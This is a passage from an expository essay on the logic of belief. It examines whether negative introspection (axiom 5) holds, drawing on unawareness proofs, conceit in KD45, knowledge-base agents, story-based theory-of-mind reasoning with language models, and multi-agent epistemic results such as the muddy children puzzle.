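They prove that no one can be unaware of anything if these requirements hold in a logic with necessitation. Suppose the man with the driveway is unaware of the regulation. Requirement 3 implies that he is unaware of his own unawareness, and requirement 1 then implies that he does not know that he does not know he is unaware. But requirement 2 makes it a theorem that he does not know he is unaware. He knows every theorem by necessitation, so he does know that he does not know he is unaware, which is a contradiction.

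The proof doesn't use either introspection axiom or assume that what people know is true, so it also applies to belief, whether the logic is KD, K5c, KD4 or KD45. Giving up negative introspection does not allow for unawareness, because all these logics keep necessitation.

KD4 does allow Ruth to lack a belief without noticing, so one of the requirements must fail in her case. Her condition, ¬Bp ∧ ¬B¬Bp, is a Moore sentence: "I do not believe p, but I do not believe that I do not believe it." In KD4 nobody can believe such a sentence about herself, which satisfies requirement 2. By necessitation, Ruth then believes that she does not believe the Moore sentence. If awareness means having a belief or believing that one lacks it, she is aware of her own unawareness, and requirement 3 fails. Watson is in the same position about the man who might have broken in.

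Dropping necessitation is not enough either. Dekel and colleagues show that if people know whatever follows from something they know, anyone who is unaware of one thing knows nothing. They find a model that meets their requirements without either principle, but in it Watson is aware of some possibilities without knowing obvious truths about them. If he is aware of p, he should at least know that if p, then p. But with this requirement added, anyone unaware of one thing is unaware of everything. This is because "If p, then p" and "If q, then q" are equivalent in a model that represents each sentence by the worlds where it is true, so anyone who knows one tautology knows them all.

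As a remedy, they suggest letting the worlds in a person's mind be less complete than the real one, so that in those worlds the regulation is neither in force nor not in force. Heifetz, Meier and Schipper (2004), in *Interactive Unawareness*, develop a model in which several people can be unaware of different things. Modica and Rustichini instead restrict the rules of inference, so that someone who knows that it is raining may infer "It is raining or the driveway is illegal" only if she is aware of both matters. *Standard State Space Models of Unawareness (Extended Abstract)* (2016) disputes the need for a remedy. It distinguishes three notions of awareness and argues that ordinary models may be inadequate for one but suit the other two.

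The man with the driveway is a convincing counterexample to negative introspection as a description of actual people. But he is equally a counterexample to necessitation, which requires him to believe that the regulations either forbid his driveway or do not. Modica and Rustichini's remedy also restores negative introspection for everything a person has in mind. A critic who wants to reject axiom 5 and keep the rest of KD4 needs someone who has considered the question, has no belief about it, and has not noticed that they have none. Ruth at the bus stop is a better example than someone who has not thought of the question.

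### Allowing for a false belief

In KD45 Ruth believes, for every p, "If I believe p, then p is true." Peter Milne objected to this in 1993, based on his condition that a logic should oblige an agent to believe only its own theorems. KD45 violates this condition because B(Bp → p) is a theorem but Bp → p is not, since people can have false beliefs. As Rieger reports, Milne complained that such a logic commits a rational person to beliefs that are "at best accidental", and he called KD45 "much too strong".

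KD4 also passes this test, as a variant of Rieger's proof for K5c shows. If a sentence is not a theorem of KD4, it is false at some world w of a serial and transitive model. We can add a new world that can access w and every world accessible from w. Accessibility remains serial and transitive, and at the new world Ruth does not believe the sentence, because it is false at w. So KD4 does not require her to believe it.

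The same construction fails for KD45. The Euclidean condition requires every accessible world to be accessible from itself. If Ruth believes something false at w, then w is not accessible from itself, so w is not accessible from any world in a KD45 model. She can therefore have false beliefs, but only at worlds she never considers possible.

Raymond Smullyan called a reasoner *conceited* if, for every proposition, she believes that if she believes it, it is true. Rieger agrees that conceit is not a virtue, since evidence can mislead even an ideal agent, who ought to be aware of that. He also shows that conceit follows from axiom 5 alone. By Löb's theorem, it is disastrous once the language contains self-referential sentences.

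For ordinary sentences, though, the charge of conceit is weaker than it sounds. In every logic here, if Ruth believes that the library is open, she also believes the conditional "If I believe that the library is open, then it is open", because it follows from "The library is open". So even in KD4 she cannot suspect that any particular belief of hers is false. She can allow for a false belief about the library only if she has no belief about it and has not noticed that she has none. She is modest only in thinking that she may have some further belief that is false.

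The modesty Rieger has in mind is closer to that of the author in the preface paradox, but K and D rule that out in KD4 too. KD45 therefore looks arrogant mostly because of something it shares with KD4. The additional conceit is that Ruth is sure which questions she has answered, accepting her answer to each of those and denying that she has an answer to any other.

Some logics that combine belief with knowledge go further and imply that the arrogant believer is right. *Doxastic Arrogance Paradox* (Wiśniewski 2025) discusses the formula BKp → p, which means that anything Ruth believes she knows is true. If this were a law of logic, anyone could establish Goldbach's conjecture, that every even number greater than 2 is the sum of two primes, by believing that she knew it. The formula follows from negative introspection for knowledge if knowledge is true, people believe what they know, and their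 beliefs are consistent. Wiśniewski derives it from a weaker premise, ¬p → K¬Kp.

| Line | Formula | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | ¬p | assumption |
| 2 | K¬Kp | from 1, by ¬p → K¬Kp |
| 3 | B¬Kp | from 2, because people believe what they know |
| 4 | ¬BKp | from 3, by axiom D |

So if p is false, Ruth does not believe that she knows it, which is equivalent to BKp → p. Wiśniewski concludes that rejecting negative introspection for knowledge does not remove the paradox. But his premise is open to Hintikka's objection that someone with a false belief may be unable to tell that it is not knowledge.

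The paradox does not affect negative introspection for belief. In Stalnaker's system, where belief obeys KD45, someone who falsely believes p also believes that she knows p, so BKp is true and p is false.

### Looking up one's own beliefs

KD45 fits some kinds of belief better than others. Wolfgang Lenzen distinguished conviction (complete certainty) from the weaker belief that something is probably true, and held that conviction obeys both introspection principles. This is plausible for someone who has considered the question. If Bob asks Ruth whether she is completely certain that the library is open and she hesitates, she can tell from her hesitation that she is not. But this assumes that she can judge her own confidence, which she fails to do in Samet's model.

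In *Introducing a Logic of False Lemmas*, Wampler-Doty follows Hintikka and Lenzen in defining an ideal believer as one who believes all logical truths and the consequences of her beliefs, and never believes a contradiction. This definition gives the logic KD, which has no introspection axiom, so idealizing the believer does not settle whether introspection holds. Wampler-Doty then represents the basis from which an agent derives her beliefs, and shows that negative introspection conflicts with other principles one might want in such a logic.

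Artificial systems can come much closer to KD45, because they can search their own records. Lakemeyer and Levesque, in *A Logic of Limited Belief with Introspection Based on Possible Worlds*, describe an agent whose beliefs all come from a knowledge base, a finite list of stored sentences. Suppose it contains "The library or the museum is open" and "If the library is open, the museum is open." These imply that the museum is open, but the agent needs one step of reasoning to find this out, so it believes it at level 1 but not at level 0.

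The agent finds out at level 0 whether it believes that it lacks this belief by searching for "The museum is open" at level 0. The search fails, so the agent replaces "I believe at level 0 that the museum is open" with "false" and concludes that it lacks the belief. Lakemeyer and Levesque prove that both introspection principles hold at every level. They also prove that, when the level and the length of the question are fixed, the time the agent needs to answer such questions grows only polynomially with the size of the knowledge base.

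However, negative introspection does not extend to higher levels. At level 0 the agent has no belief about whether it will believe at level 1 that the museum is open. It never believes at one level that it lacks a belief at a higher one, because it would have to do the extra reasoning to find out. For example, if nothing in its knowledge base concerns the park, it does not believe at level 1 that the park is open, but at level 0 it does not believe that it lacks this level 1 belief.

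The agent departs from KD45 in other ways. At low levels it misses consequences of its beliefs, and it may store contradictory sentences. Lakemeyer and Levesque show that requiring consistency would force the agent to do full logical reasoning even at level 0, which would defeat the purpose of having levels.

*Mind the Perspective* (Lei, Hu and colleagues, 2026) uses KD45 for the beliefs of characters in stories. In a typical story, Alice puts something in a box and leaves, and Bob moves it to a drawer. The paper's system, which uses a language model to interpret the text, works out Alice's perspective by keeping what she saw and, for what she missed, repeating what she last saw. Applying the same procedure to that perspective leaves it unchanged. So if Alice believes something, she believes that she believes it (axiom 4), and if she doesn't believe something, she believes that she doesn't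 (axiom 5).

Using this method, GPT-5.4 and Qwen3.5 answered every question correctly on Hi-ToM, a test that includes questions about what one character thinks another thinks, up to four layers deep. The method works well because the answers depend on what each character has seen. It also treats anything missing from a character's perspective as false, so a character never lacks a view. Its success is therefore poor evidence that real people notice when they lack a belief.

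Even a believer with a searchable list of beliefs may violate axiom 5. Pardo and Schneider (2017), in *Model Checking Social Network Models*, give each user of a social network a list of stored sentences and count her as knowing whatever follows from it. They say "know" because it sounds more natural in a privacy policy, but users can be wrong, so the logic is one of belief. Suppose Alice has seen Bob's post from the pub and believes he was there. Charlie has seen a later post from the library, but Alice has not.

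Pardo and Schneider stipulate that whenever a user's list implies a sentence, it also implies that she believes that sentence. This gives axiom 4. Axiom 5 fails because Alice does not believe Bob was in the library, but nothing on her list implies that she lacks this belief.

The two systems differ in what they do when a search fails. Lakemeyer and Levesque assume that the stored sentences are all the agent believes, so a failed search shows that the agent lacks the belief. Pardo and Schneider's users can only draw conclusions from what is on the list, which does not usually include statements about what is missing from it. The designers could add "Alice does not believe that Bob was in the library", but they would have to delete it when she saw his post. They can keep "Alice believes that Bob was in the pub" as her list grows, as long as she never gives up that belief.

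This seems the best reason for treating the two introspection principles differently. Positive introspection requires that when an agent believes something, she also believes that she believes it. Negative introspection also requires her to survey everything she believes and recognize that the survey is complete. A computer with a fixed list can do this, and perhaps a person can do it for the few questions she is considering, but it is a much stronger demand on anyone who is still learning.

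### Beliefs about other people's beliefs

Game theorists and computer scientists usually assume KD45 or something stronger without discussing it. *When Do Introspection Axioms Matter for Multi-Agent Epistemic Reasoning?* (Ding, Holliday and Zhang 2019) explains why this is often harmless. People trying to predict one another need to think about what others believe about them, but rarely about what they themselves believe they believe.

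Their example is the puzzle of the muddy children. A parent tells three children that at least one of them has mud on her forehead. Each child can see the others' foreheads but not her own. Ann and Beth are muddy and Carol is clean. The parent asks any child who knows that she is muddy to step forward, and nobody does. Ann then reasons that if she were clean, Beth would have seen no mud on anyone else and would have stepped forward, so she concludes that she is muddy. To work this out, Ann has to think about Beth's beliefs but not about her own.

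Ding and colleagues call a formula *agent-alternating* if no agent's belief appears directly inside another belief of the same agent. "Ann believes that Beth believes that Ann believes p" is agent-alternating, but "Ann believes that Ann believes p" is not. They prove that KD and KD45 have the same agent-alternating theorems. KD4 lies between these logics, so it also has the same ones.

To prove this, they rebuild a model so that each world records a path of steps on which no agent moves twice in a row. Evaluating an agent-alternating formula never requires checking what Ann believes at a world whose path ends with her step, so we can choose which worlds she considers possible there. If we choose the same ones as before her step, her accessibility relation becomes transitive and Euclidean, and every agent-alternating formula keeps its truth value at the starting world.

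KD45 is convenient for a theorist who needs only agent-alternating formulas, because every formula in KD45 is equivalent to one. For example, BBp is equivalent to Bp, and B¬Bp is equivalent to ¬Bp, so the theorist can delete Ann's beliefs about her own beliefs. But this convenience doesn't show that the three claims about Ruth are contradictory. All of them place one of her beliefs directly inside another, so the theorem doesn't cover them.

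The theorem also does not extend to knowledge, because adding introspection yields new agent-alternating theorems once the logic includes the axiom that whatever people know is true. Positive introspection also matters in some reasoning about groups. Robert Aumann proved that two people who start with the same probabilities cannot agree to disagree. If their current probabilities for an event are common knowledge between them, those probabilities must be equal. Ding and colleagues cite proofs that Aumann's theorem fails without positive introspection.
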